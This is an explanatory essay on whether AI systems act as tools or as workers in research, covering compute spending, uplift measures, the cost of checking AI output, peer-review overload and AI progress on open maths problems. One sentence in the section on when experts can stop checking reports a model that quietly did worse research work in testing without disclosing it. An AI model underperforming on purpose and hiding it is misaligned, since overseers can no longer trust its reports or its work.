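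They calculate from these results that a company doing this kind of research should spend 29 to 44 percent of its budget on computing. In most scientific fields at US universities, equipment and software account for less than 20 percent of research spending. They estimate that productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year if all US research came to depend on computing as much as computer vision does. It grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year from 1948 to 2021.

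This shows that a tool could speed up growth, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The university figures leave out corporate laboratories and many other costs. Benjamin Jones puts everything except labor at about a third of research spending, which suggests a smaller change. The estimate also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the US economy's λ/β of 0.32 instead of 0.8, the same increase in κ would raise growth by about two-thirds instead of more than doubling it. Computer vision also has plenty of labeled images, while data in many other fields are scarce and expensive.

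Besiroglu and colleagues assume σ is 1, and their own estimates cluster closely around that value. But their figures count only the computing power for each model's final training run, so they provide little evidence about the experiments that came before it.

The mechanism matters more to the argument about past tools than the exact estimate does. It is another reason why earlier computers being tools does not fully explain the steady growth.

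### A rule of thumb for AI research

For AI companies, Ryan Greenblatt suggests a simple formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of progress in algorithms ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

One model treats the pace of research as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor is how many times as fast a company's staff work and compute is the computing power for experiments. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both labor and compute doubles the pace. If staff work 3.5 times as fast with the same compute, the pace roughly doubles, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2.

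Greenblatt bases the exponents on judgment and considers two quite different pairs somewhat plausible:

| Exponents (labor, compute) | Pace with 3.5 times the labor | Pace with 30 times the labor | Labor needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.5 times | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 2.0 times | 6.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 2.4 times | 11 times | 2.7 times |

The formula is meant for increases of less than about 30-fold. It describes the immediate change in pace, before ideas get harder to find. It also gives more weight to researchers' speed than to their number, so tripling the number of researchers would help less than tripling everyone's speed.

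AI progress as a whole would speed up less than algorithmic progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly provide. With that split, labor would have to be about 5.3 times as fast to double overall progress.

AI could therefore do everything a researcher does and still speed up research by only a few times, if the means of testing ideas did not increase. The reply to the skeptics holds only if those means grow too, or if AI researchers can manage with less of them. In AI research, they are growing quickly. If research compute grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with the total stock of chips, Greenblatt's formula implies that this alone would multiply the pace of research by about 1.7 each year, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Nobody can build particle accelerators or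 recruit patients for clinical trials nearly that fast.

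## Whether a tool can be told apart from a worker

People who expect AI to speed up research treat earlier computers as tools and AI as a possible source of labor. This distinction helps their argument only if there is a way to tell tools from labor, and people use at least five definitions of labor: an input that nobody owns, one that takes a person's place, one that works without supervision, one that decides what to work on, or one that adds results even when people work no extra hours.

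Four cases show how much these definitions differ: a pocket calculator, a human computer of the 1940s, AlphaFold, and an AI agent that runs a research project for a week. An agent is an AI system that plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out.

| Definition | Pocket calculator | Human computer | AlphaFold | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Capital | Labor | Capital | Capital or a purchased service |
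| Substitution | Replaces single sums | Replaces an engineer's calculations | Replaces one step in studying a protein | Replaces many tasks, perhaps a whole project |
| Autonomy | None | Can finish a worksheet | Can finish a prediction | Can work for a week |
| Direction | The user decides everything | A planner chooses the problem and the method | A scientist chooses the protein and uses the result | A person sets the goal and the agent makes smaller choices |
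| Adding more | Helps until everyone has one | Helps while calculations are in short supply | Helps while predictions are in short supply | Helps until people can't keep up |

### Ownership

Economists count machines, buildings and software as capital and people's work as labor. By this definition AI is capital. Countries calculate GDP under shared rules, most recently the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). A draft chapter by the United Nations classifies AI as a "special type of software," which makes it a fixed asset, like a factory. The draft notes that most fixed assets get worse with age, but an AI system that learns may improve with use, so statisticians can assume that it lasts longer.

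*Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, the guidance from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts behind this decision, describes AI as a program that may be "intended to replace human intervention" but still classifies it as software. A laboratory that pays a monthly fee for AI, without a long contract, is buying a service, just as it would have been if it had hired an outside firm of human computers.

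Classifying by ownership separates the human computer from the other three cases, but it groups the calculator with the agent. It would also put a machine that could do everything a scientist does in that group. The skeptics are right that AI is capital, as earlier computers were, but we can't infer from this how much it will speed up research.

### Substitution

The same thing can be a substitute or a complement, depending on whether the question is about a task, a job or a whole project. Desk calculators replaced mental arithmetic but complemented the human computers, who used them to do calculations for a living. Langley's human computers replaced the engineers at one task and complemented them in the rest of their work. AlphaFold can replace some of the laboratory work needed to find a protein's shape, which makes a chemist who needs that shape more productive. An AI agent might replace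 a research assistant and complement the scientist in charge.

Jones and Tonetti discuss a similar puzzle in economics. The usual equation for the whole economy has one number for the productivity of machines and another for the productivity of workers. A computer that is twice as good could count as two old computers, which would raise the first number, or as extra time for its user, which would raise the second. Many economists have chosen the first option and used the falling price of computers to measure the improvement, but Jones and Tonetti doubt that this is obviously right.

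Their own model avoids the puzzle by treating each task separately. A better computer raises machine productivity at the tasks computers already do, but it does not make people better at the tasks they do without one. People's wages can still rise because the tasks complement each other.

Jones and Tonetti get a different result when they add the tasks together. In US private business, the usual equation implies that worker productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, while machine productivity fell by 1.0 percent a year. The machines were improving, but as they took over more tasks, a given stock of machines had to cover more of the work, while workers could concentrate on less of it. Figures for the whole economy can therefore make machines that replaced people at one task after another look like machines that made people more productive. Such figures are poor evidence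 that past technology amplified workers rather than replacing them.

### Autonomy

Perhaps a tool waits for someone to use it, while a worker can get on with the job. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, built an economic model around this difference. Each person in it has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that the person can solve. Workers try one problem each and take the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver." One solver can support this many workers:

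workers per solver = 1 / (h (1 − z))

- z is the workers' knowledge.
- h is the time the solver spends on each request, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem.

If z and h are both 0.5, one solver can support four workers. With a solver whose knowledge is 0.9, the team solves 3.6 problems on average. The same five people would solve 2.9 if they all worked alone.

AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can take on problems themselves or give advice, while non-autonomous agents can only give advice. The two kinds have different effects on experts and novices:

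- **Autonomous AI** helps the most knowledgeable people most. An expert with knowledge of 0.9 could lead four agents with knowledge of 0.5. The team would solve 3.6 problems, renting the agents would cost the equivalent of 2, and the expert would keep 1.6. Novices have to compete with the agents for routine work, so they gain only if the AI knows enough to give them good help.
- **Non-autonomous AI** helps the least knowledgeable people most, provided it knows enough to be worth asking. It gives them cheap advice and can't take their work. Experts do worse than they would with autonomous AI, because it can't do routine work for them and may compete with them as an adviser.

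Total output is higher with autonomous AI, but experts gain only if there are some problems AI can't solve. If it could solve all of them, the most knowledgeable people would lose too.

Ide and Talamàs use the model to explain evidence that seems contradictory. In several studies of AI assistants, including one at a customer support center, the least skilled workers gained most. Yet after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, job postings for entry-level office work fell while postings for senior roles rose. They suggest that the assistants could only advise, whereas employers may have expected AI to do routine work by itself. This is plausible, but the job postings are the weaker evidence because hiring also responds to things like interest rates.

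A definition of labor based on autonomy has to require more than running without help, since a weather simulation can do that for hours without being a worker. Ide and Talamàs use "autonomy" to mean the ability to take on a piece of work and try to solve whatever problem comes up. The week-long agent meets that standard, but the calculator does not. AlphaFold is closer to the calculator, since it answers one kind of question when someone asks. But Ide and Talamàs don't model where the problems come from, so even the autonomous agents in their model don't have to choose what to work on.

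### Direction

Choosing a question and judging the answer may be what makes someone a researcher. Thomas Davidson, in *A relational approach to agentic AI in social science research* (2026), divides research projects into roles and tasks. (This Davidson is a sociologist at Rutgers University, not the Tom Davidson who studies AI and growth.) The essay describes four kinds of team:

- In a traditional team, a professor might lead a graduate student who runs the analysis and two undergraduates who label data.
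- In augmented research, the professor works alone and uses AI for help with each task.
- In automated research, the professor gives instructions to one agent. It passes tasks to other agents that write code, draft the paper and criticize the draft.
- In a hybrid team, the professor and students all use AI, and their roles can change. For example, the graduate student might take over decisions that the professor used to make.

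The professor leads all four teams. Davidson doubts that AI can replace the professor entirely unless it becomes better than any researcher, and expects hybrid teams to work best. These are Davidson's judgments, and the essay does not compare the teams' results.

Labor includes much more than directing the research. The human computers who filled in other people's worksheets directed no research, but somebody had to do their work, and a shortage of people to do it held up the Army's firing tables. Defining labor as direction would exclude both their work and that of the two undergraduates.

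It is also hard to say who directs a project, because people make choices at many levels. A funder may choose the field, a professor the question and a student the statistical test. An agent that works for a week makes many choices like the student's, such as which experiment to run next and whether a strange result is a mistake. Direction still matters for the pace of research. If only people can direct projects, their time will eventually limit what any number of agents can achieve.

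### Adding machines but not human hours

A more useful test is to add machines while people's hours stay the same. If the laboratory keeps getting more results, the machines are supplying labor. If the gains soon stop, the machines are tools that need more people to use them.

Suppose an agent finishes one project a week, and a scientist has to spend four hours on each project to choose the question and check the answer. The number of finished projects is then the smaller of two numbers:

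- the number of agents
- the scientist's weekly hours divided by the hours each project needs from the scientist

A scientist who works 40 hours a week can keep 10 agents busy, and an eleventh adds nothing. If better AI cuts the scientist's part to 24 minutes per project, 100 agents are useful. If the scientist's part falls to zero, there is no limit to the number of useful agents. With pocket calculators, the gains stop at about one per person.

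In the other two cases, whether adding more helps depends on what is scarce. Another human computer helped the Army as long as calculations were delaying its firing tables. Running AlphaFold on more chips helps a laboratory that is waiting for predictions, but not one that already has every protein shape it needs.

Ide and Talamàs's model shows the same contrast in the price of computing power. They assume there is more computing power than people can work with. If AI agents are autonomous, the spare ones solve problems alone, so an extra unit of computing power rents for the value of what one agent can produce. If agents can only advise, the spare ones have nobody to help, and the price falls to zero. The high price of real AI chips doesn't prove that AI is autonomous, because chips may simply be scarce.

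Gains can also shrink for reasons unrelated to human hours. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of extra engineers will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over. This limit would apply to extra people as well as extra machines. A fair test would therefore compare adding machines with adding people, and give both enough equipment for their experiments.

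### Faster researchers or more of them

AI companies more often ask how useful their AI is overall. Thomas Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, distinguishes two measures:

- **Serial researcher uplift** of 3 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast.
- **Parallel researcher uplift** of 3 means that AI is as useful as having three times as many researchers.

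Redwood Research defines both by a choice in which the company either keeps its AI or gives it up in exchange for faster staff or more staff. The uplift is the increase in staff speed or numbers that would make the company indifferent. Faster staff would do everything faster, including meetings, thinking and writing code, and any extra staff would have the same mix of skills and knowledge of the company as the current staff.

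Serial uplift (faster researchers) speeds up research more than the same amount of parallel uplift (more researchers). Someone who works twice as fast finishes every step of a project in half the time, while two people may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. If λ, the measure of how much extra researchers help, is 0.5 and everyone has enough equipment, it takes 16 times as many researchers to match a team that works four times as fast.

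The AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* illustrates why time matters with an imaginary company called SlowCorp. It has a fifth of a normal AI company's staff, no researchers of above-average ability, and about one week for every year the normal company has. The less someone thinks SlowCorp would achieve relative to the normal company, the larger the speed-up they should expect from AI researchers who are faster, better and more numerous than people. But the comparison may not work equally well in both directions, because a company that does its most valuable work first would lose more from a shortage of time than it would gain from extra time.

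Neither kind of uplift shows whether AI is a tool or a worker, because both compare a company's current AI with no AI, rather than with slightly more. Computers provide a large uplift, since a modern laboratory would slow enormously without them, but they are still tools because giving each scientist a second one would barely help.

### When AI changes the work

Uplift is also hard to measure, because researchers with AI don't do the same work as before. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on code and 20 on everything else, and AI makes coding 10 times as fast. In the simplest of Kwa's models, the value of the research is proportional to the square root of code multiplied by other work. The researcher goes on spending half the week on code and now writes 10 times as much. Four reasonable questions about this researcher have very different answers:

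| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could the researcher do the old work? | 40 ÷ (2 + 20) | 1.8 times |
| How much faster would a researcher without AI have to be to produce research of equal value? | √10 | 3.2 times |
| How much longer would this week's work take without AI? | (200 + 20) ÷ 40 | 5.5 times |
| How much longer would just the coding take without AI? | 200 ÷ 20 | 10 times |

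Serial uplift is the figure of 3.2. The figure of 10 is close to the time savings factor in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which covers only tasks people did with AI. In a March 2026 poll for Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median employee reported producing about 4 times as much output with AI. If that meant a week's work would take four times as long without AI, serial uplift would be about 2.6 in this model.

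The time AI saves on a task can be a poor guide to the task's value. Kwa says METR staff now use AI to write code they would never have written by hand, such as code to draw a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. Writing that code by hand might take 20 times as long without the diagram being worth 20 times as much.

A reader of the Redwood Research post pointed out in a comment that speeding up the staff would not reproduce the company's current work either. Writing code by hand would still be slow compared with other work, so very fast people would write less of it than people with AI do and spend more of their time on other things. To estimate uplift, employees therefore have to compare their company with an imaginary one that does different work. The problem is just as bad for electronic computers. Nobody would have employed 204,800 people to forecast the weather,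 so that number is a poor measure of how much a forecast was worth.

### Whether AI differs from earlier software

Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has said that earlier software was a set of tools but that AI is "workers that can actually use tools." The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2025), in *Jet Planes for the Mind*, replies that complex software has always been partly a worker. Amazon's website, for example, searches a catalog, works out taxes, takes payments, and sends instructions to warehouse robots and people. O'Reilly still prefers to call AI a tool, because a person starts the work, supervises it and judges the result. O'Reilly also thinks the word affects how companies behave, because managers who see AI as a worker will automate what they already do, while those who see it as a tool will have their staff take on harder problems.

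That may be good advice for managers, but it doesn't show what AI can do. The Amazon example is more useful, because the website can handle more orders if the company adds servers, without hiring more programmers. Output that grows with machines alone is therefore not new. But the millionth order can be worth as much to Amazon as the first, whereas extra machines in research have to find something new, because a second copy of a proof is worth almost nothing.

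The linguist Josef Fruehwald (2026), in *LLMs are Not Just Another Research Automation*, argues that agents built on language models differ from earlier research software. Fruehwald writes programs that measure vowels in recordings. Linguists once printed an image of each vowel and measured it with a ruler. The software saves them that work, so they start interpreting the data sooner, often with more data and new questions. An agent can also write and run the whole analysis and then write up the results.

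Whether an AI system is a tool or a worker depends more on the range of tasks it can do, and whether it can connect them without help, than on how it learned. Ide and Talamàs offer a reason to see AI as different in kind from ordinary software, which follows written rules. AI can learn from examples things that experts know but can't fully explain. But AlphaFold learned from examples too, and it does only one step of the research.

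Fruehwald mainly objects that using agents in this way treats papers as the purpose of science and leaves out human understanding. What counts as output depends on the purpose of research. If research exists so that people can understand the world, output can't grow for long unless people spend more time learning from it. If research exists to produce better drugs and chips, machines might supply much more output while people's hours stay the same.

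### Whether output grows with machines alone

For the argument about growth, the best way to distinguish tools from labor is by how long the gains continue as machines are added and human hours stay fixed. The sooner the gains stop, the more the machines are tools rather than labor. The difference is one of degree, and people can measure it by how many machines each person can keep usefully busy.

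Whether a machine counts as a tool or a worker also depends on how broadly the task is defined. ENIAC supplied labor for calculating trajectories but was only a tool for making firing tables, which also needed people's work. Similarly, an AI agent could supply labor for a week-long project and still be a tool for a field in which people choose all the projects.

An AI company could test this directly by giving some randomly chosen teams twice as many agents and others twice as many people, while leaving the rest unchanged. All the teams would need enough research compute. If the teams with more agents gained about as much as the teams with more people, the agents would be supplying research labor at that scale. The result might not hold at a larger scale, since a scientist who can keep up with 20 agents may not be able to keep up with 1,000.

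The company would also have to count the hours of people outside the teams. A team could double its papers without working more if it stopped checking them and left journal reviewers to find the mistakes. The growth in output would seem to come from machines alone, even though the reviewers were doing more work.

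## Checking results: why AI output may still need experts

Deciding whether a result is right and worth having takes expert time and other resources. If AI systems are often wrong and only experts can tell when, the time experts have for checking limits the number of usable results, however many copies of the AI are running.

### What a good result costs

Suppose a scientist working alone needs 40 hours to get a result. An AI system can attempt the same problem at almost no cost, but some attempts fail:

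1. The AI produces an attempt.
2. An expert spends some hours finding out whether it is right.
3. If it is wrong, the expert discards it and checks another.

On average, the expert has to check two attempts to find a good one if half are right, and ten if a tenth are right. In general:

expert hours per good result = hours per check ÷ share of attempts that are right

If checking an attempt takes 8 hours and half the attempts are right, each good result takes 16 hours of an expert's time instead of 40, so the expert gets 2.5 times as many. But the expert can check only five attempts in a 40-hour week. If a thousand copies of the AI each produce one attempt that week, the expert won't have time to check 995 of them.

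| Attempts that are right | Hours per check | Expert hours per good result | Results compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8 | 80 | 0.5 times |
| 20 percent | 8 | 40 | The same |
| 50 percent | 8 | 16 | 2.5 times |
| 100 percent | 8 | 8 | 5 times |
| All, because a machine has discarded the failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 times |

When only one attempt in ten is right, the expert would do better to ignore the AI. Even if every attempt were right, the gain would be only 5-fold if the expert still spent 8 hours checking each one. A larger gain requires faster checking. In the 80-fold case, the expert only has to confirm that the AI answered the right question.

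The formula overestimates checking time when wrong attempts are easy to spot. If experts can reject a wrong attempt in 1 hour but need 8 to confirm a right one, and one attempt in ten is right, each good result takes an average of 17 hours of checking rather than 80. But the formula also assumes that experts catch every error. Suppose they accept all the right attempts and a tenth of the wrong ones. Then about 9 percent of the accepted results are wrong if half the attempts were right, and about 47 percent are wrong if only one in ten was.

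### Judgment and verification in economics

Agrawal and colleagues use a similar calculation in their model of science. They calculate scientific productivity by multiplying a team's productivity at four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. Low productivity at any stage lowers the result.

The main example is a team looking for a drug that binds to a faulty protein. AI suggests molecules, and scientists test them. For the last two stages, the model calculates the rate of successes by multiplying the chance that a suggested molecule works by the number of tests a scientist can do in a given time. If half the molecules work and a test takes 8 hours, each success takes an average of 16 hours. Better suggestions can at most double this rate, since at best every molecule works, and any further increase requires faster tests.

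Agrawal and colleagues expect people to keep supplying judgment, which includes deciding what a result means and whether it matters. In one study they describe, an algorithm altered defendants' mug shots to raise the predicted chance that a judge would release them before trial. The algorithm had found a pattern, but people were needed to turn it into a hypothesis. They compared the original and altered photos and worked out that the defendants looked better groomed and had fuller faces in the altered ones.

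They also compare AI to a microscope. Microscope users need practice to tell a real structure from a flaw in the slide or the instrument. AI output, like that of older research tools, therefore needs an expert to interpret it.

They assume that judgment will stay hard for AI for about ten years, but some of the evidence was already changing as they wrote. One of their examples of human judgment was ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to guess a rule from a few examples. They noted that newer AI models were doing much better at these puzzles by May 2025.

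Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to take over much of this judgment and argue that verification will be the lasting limit. A manager who can judge one AI agent's work may not have time to judge a hundred agents' work. In their model, a company can safely give a task to AI only if two conditions hold:

- The AI costs less than a person would.
- Checking its work costs less than the most the company is willing to spend on checking.

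They calculate the cost of checking as:

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail. Experts can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it, but they also charge more. An expert who checks twice as fast for three times the hourly wage costs 50 percent more per check.

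Catalini and colleagues call the share of AI work that meets both conditions the "verifiable share," and only this share adds to useful output. An expert who can check five attempts a week can check half of the AI's attempts if it makes 10 a week but only 5 percent if it makes 100, though the amount of checked work is the same. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use much of the unchecked work anyway, because the companies get the savings while other people bear part of the harm.

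Some results are much easier to check than others. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein shapes as easy cases, since people can confirm the answer without knowing how the AI found it. Their example of a hard case is thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

The argument is mostly theoretical, and part of its conclusion follows from how the model defines verification. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a standard test on a program, the model classes that check as ordinary work instead of verification. Whatever verification is left therefore needs people by definition. The important question is how much will be left, which can't be determined from the equations.

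### How accurate AI research reports are

Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, has had one of the more careful audits. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, then writes three or four reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to check them by redoing the analysis or looking for support in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

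| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
| Combining the two into an interpretation | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

The interpretations are usually what readers most want from a report, and about two in five were wrong. Judging by the percentages, there were only 19 interpretations, so the true rate could be quite different. Kosmos dates from November 2025, and newer systems may be more accurate.

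One Kosmos run shows why interpretations are hard to check. Kosmos analyzed chemicals in the brains of mice, using data from a study of how cooling protects the brain from injury. It reached the same main conclusion as the human scientists, that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. It then tried to rule out the possibility that the brains were also making new ones. But the data recorded only the amount of each chemical at one moment, which can't show how fast cells produce it. Rerunning the code would not have revealed this mistake, because spotting it required knowing what the measurements could show.

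Mitchener and colleagues still report large time savings. Seven academic groups estimated that a full Kosmos run did work that would have taken them about six months on average. A separate estimate, based on the number of papers Kosmos read and analyses it ran, gave about four months. This figure is based on an expert needing 15 minutes to read a paper and 2 hours to do an analysis.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how long checking would take. The percentages imply that 55 of the statements came from data analysis and 28 from the literature. Redoing each analysis and reading one paper for each literature statement would take about 117 hours, or three working weeks, for three reports. If a typical run needs about that much checking, an expert gets four to six months of work for three weeks of effort, a gain of about 6 to 9 times. This leaves out the interpretations and any statements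 the experts didn't check, so the real gain is probably smaller. It could still be large, but it is far smaller than the ratio of six months to 12 hours.

### More papers than reviewers

Scientific publishing shows what can happen when papers become easier to write but not to check. The website arXiv posts research papers before journals have reviewed them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions roughly doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools that speed up parts of research.

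In October 2026 arXiv introduced a stopgap limit on how often one person can submit. The limit is two papers a month, according to the astrophysics blog telescoper (2026), which points out that large collaborations could get around it by taking turns to submit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received 42,000 new papers in October.

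Journals and conferences, which are supposed to check papers more thoroughly, are under similar pressure. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026), the scientist Turner describes how a journal turned down a paper unread because it had too few reviewers. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months. Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026) describes one proposal for coping with more submissions and fewer reviewers. Maintainers of open-source software have a related problem, since AI can write a code change in minutes but somebody still has to review it.

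The supply of reviewers can grow, though. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before. Its review committee tripled to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, so it had more reviewers per paper than before. But Verma notes that much reviewing is unpaid work by graduate students and other early-career researchers, who could otherwise spend the time on their own research. The submission figures don't show how many of the extra papers are wrong, or how many exist only because of AI.

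Fully automated systems could make the imbalance much worse. The computer scientist Zhang Zheng describes one such system, FARS, in *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026), a Huxiu essay about AI turning research into a "scientific automaton." In its first public run, FARS, built by the Shanghai company Analemma, wrote 100 short papers on AI in 228 hours. If one expert took 8 hours to check each paper, checking them all would take 20 weeks of full-time work.

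AI could also reduce the number of people able to check its work. Researchers learn to recognize suspicious results partly by doing routine research themselves, and Catalini and colleagues warn that automating this work removes that training. Zhang describes a doctoral student who used an elegant mathematical method that brought no improvement. When asked why, the student didn't know, because an AI had suggested the method. This is only an anecdote. Catalini and colleagues also suggest that AI could train people faster through simulated practice.

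### Whether AI can check AI

If AI can do research, it may also be able to review it. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts well to help authors improve their drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged which reviews were better, and former journal editors also judged a sample.

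The AI reviews beat the human reviews on every measure and contained incorrect claims about a third as often. This is strong evidence that AI can help with checking, especially since the human reviews were unusually good. But AI did most of the judging, and King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers. They also cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. In one, human reviewers of 119 medical papers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, editors of a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

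An imperfect AI checker could still save experts a lot of time. Suppose one attempt in ten is right, and a checker passes all the right attempts but rejects 90 percent of the wrong ones. About 53 percent of the attempts that reach the expert are then right. Each good result takes about 15 expert hours instead of 80, which turns AI from a net loss into a 2.6-fold gain.

A second checker that catches 90 percent of the remaining errors would raise the gain to 4.6-fold, but one that misses the same errors as the first would add nothing. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems with similar designs may make similar mistakes and miss them in each other's work. Using models from different companies, as King and Worthington did, should help, but those models may have been trained on much of the same text. People may also try to deceive an AI checker, and Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant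 to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that this is not hard to do.

An AI reviewer gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.05 on the scale used by ICLR, a leading AI conference. Papers that people submitted to the 2026 conference averaged 4.21, and the accepted ones averaged 5.39. But when Zhang asked a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University about them, the professor placed the FARS papers in the bottom half compared with typical work by the university's doctoral students. One professor's opinion is weak evidence, and those students may well be better than the average person who submits to ICLR. Still, a high score from an AI reviewer doesn't show that an expert would find a paper worth reading.

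Tests that don't rely on an AI's opinion are more trustworthy than those that do. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and programmers can run software to see whether it works. Zhang therefore expects the whole cycle of research to be automated first in mathematics and computing, while other fields will need robots to run experiments. An expert still has to make sure that the test matches the question, because a program can pass all its tests and fail at something nobody thought to test.

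### When experts can stop checking

People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison also counts the time spent checking their work. Suppose a second expert spends 8 hours checking each result that a scientist produces alone, and 90 percent of those results are right. A good result without AI then takes about 53 hours of work rather than 40. If half the AI's attempts are right, the gain from using it rises from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold.

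In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found errors of this kind in experts' work. They collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model working as an agent with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. It seemed at first to have missed several more, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and concluded that the model's answers were right.

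At this level of accuracy, it may not be worth checking every answer. If a check takes 8 hours and finds every error, it saves time only when skipping it would lose more than 8 hours on average. If half the answers are wrong, a check is worthwhile when a mistake would lose more than 16 hours. If 2 percent are wrong, the threshold is 400 hours. But the physics test had only 50 problems and Chandra and colleagues ran it once, so the model's true error rate on such problems could be closer to 10 percent, which would put the threshold at 80 hours.

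Kathleen McNulty checked her trajectory calculations every four lines, but scientists now rarely check a computer's arithmetic by hand. If AI became equally reliable at a type of research, people could use most of its results without checking them, and their working hours would no longer limit how much of that research gets done.

However, errors may become harder to find as they become rarer. Some of the weaker models in the physics test made mistakes that an expert would have spotted at once, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems with web access, made subtler errors. In one case, it took its starting values from a relevant published paper, although the problem specified different ones. Experts could therefore have fewer errors to correct in a better model's work but need more time for each check.

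Anyone who trusts unchecked AI work also assumes that the system is performing as well as it can. In testing, a model did worse work on some research without disclosing it, a risk that microscopes and calculators don't pose.

The physics problems also cover only one part of research. Each had a definite answer, and experts had already chosen the question. Chandra and colleagues say that current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. They also say that when asked for new problems, the agents tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting. The researchers base these impressions on experience and say they can't quantify them. If they are right, experts will still have to choose the questions and decide which answers matter, even in fields where they no longer need to check the calculations.

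## Mathematics, where a computer can check the result

If AI remains a tool because its results are hard to check, it should start to replace researchers first in mathematics. Mathematicians need little equipment, and a computer can check a proof line by line if somebody writes it in a suitable language. In the second half of 2026, AI did begin to solve many famous open problems.

### How a computer checks a proof

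Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author might write the numbers as 2a and 2b, give their sum as 2(a + b), and name the rule of algebra that justifies the step. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from earlier ones and a few axioms, and rejects the proof if a step is missing. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

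The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. A conjecture about prime numbers that accidentally covered no numbers would be easy to prove but worthless. Someone therefore has to read the statement, though not the proof.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems, or people with AI's help, resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

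An older estimate of the normal pace is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after being proposed. At that rate, resolving 32 problems out of 100 would take about 56 years. AI Impacts warns that the data have several biases.

| Period or estimate | Problems resolved per year, out of 100 |
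|---|---|
| Half-life of 100 years | 0.7 |
| Average for 1992–2025 | Less than 1 |
| Best year before 2026 | 4 |
| Six months to early December 2026 | 64 (32 in half a year) |

The recent pace is 16 times the old record and about 70 times the earlier average. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that show a conjecture to be false) made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

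A problem that is mentioned often is famous but not necessarily important. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare pairs of problems and judge which matters more. One OpenAI release in October covered 90 of those 500, so the wave of results does not depend on djbinder's way of ranking. But both lists include only questions that somebody had already asked, so they leave out new theories, new definitions and results that nobody had conjectured. For instance, the mathematician David Bessis recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy* that his best theorem was an informal remark on the last slide of a talk, and that he never wrote it up.

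A problem newly marked "solved" may have been solved years earlier. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of Paul Erdős's questions went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some of them because people found or confirmed solutions that were years old.

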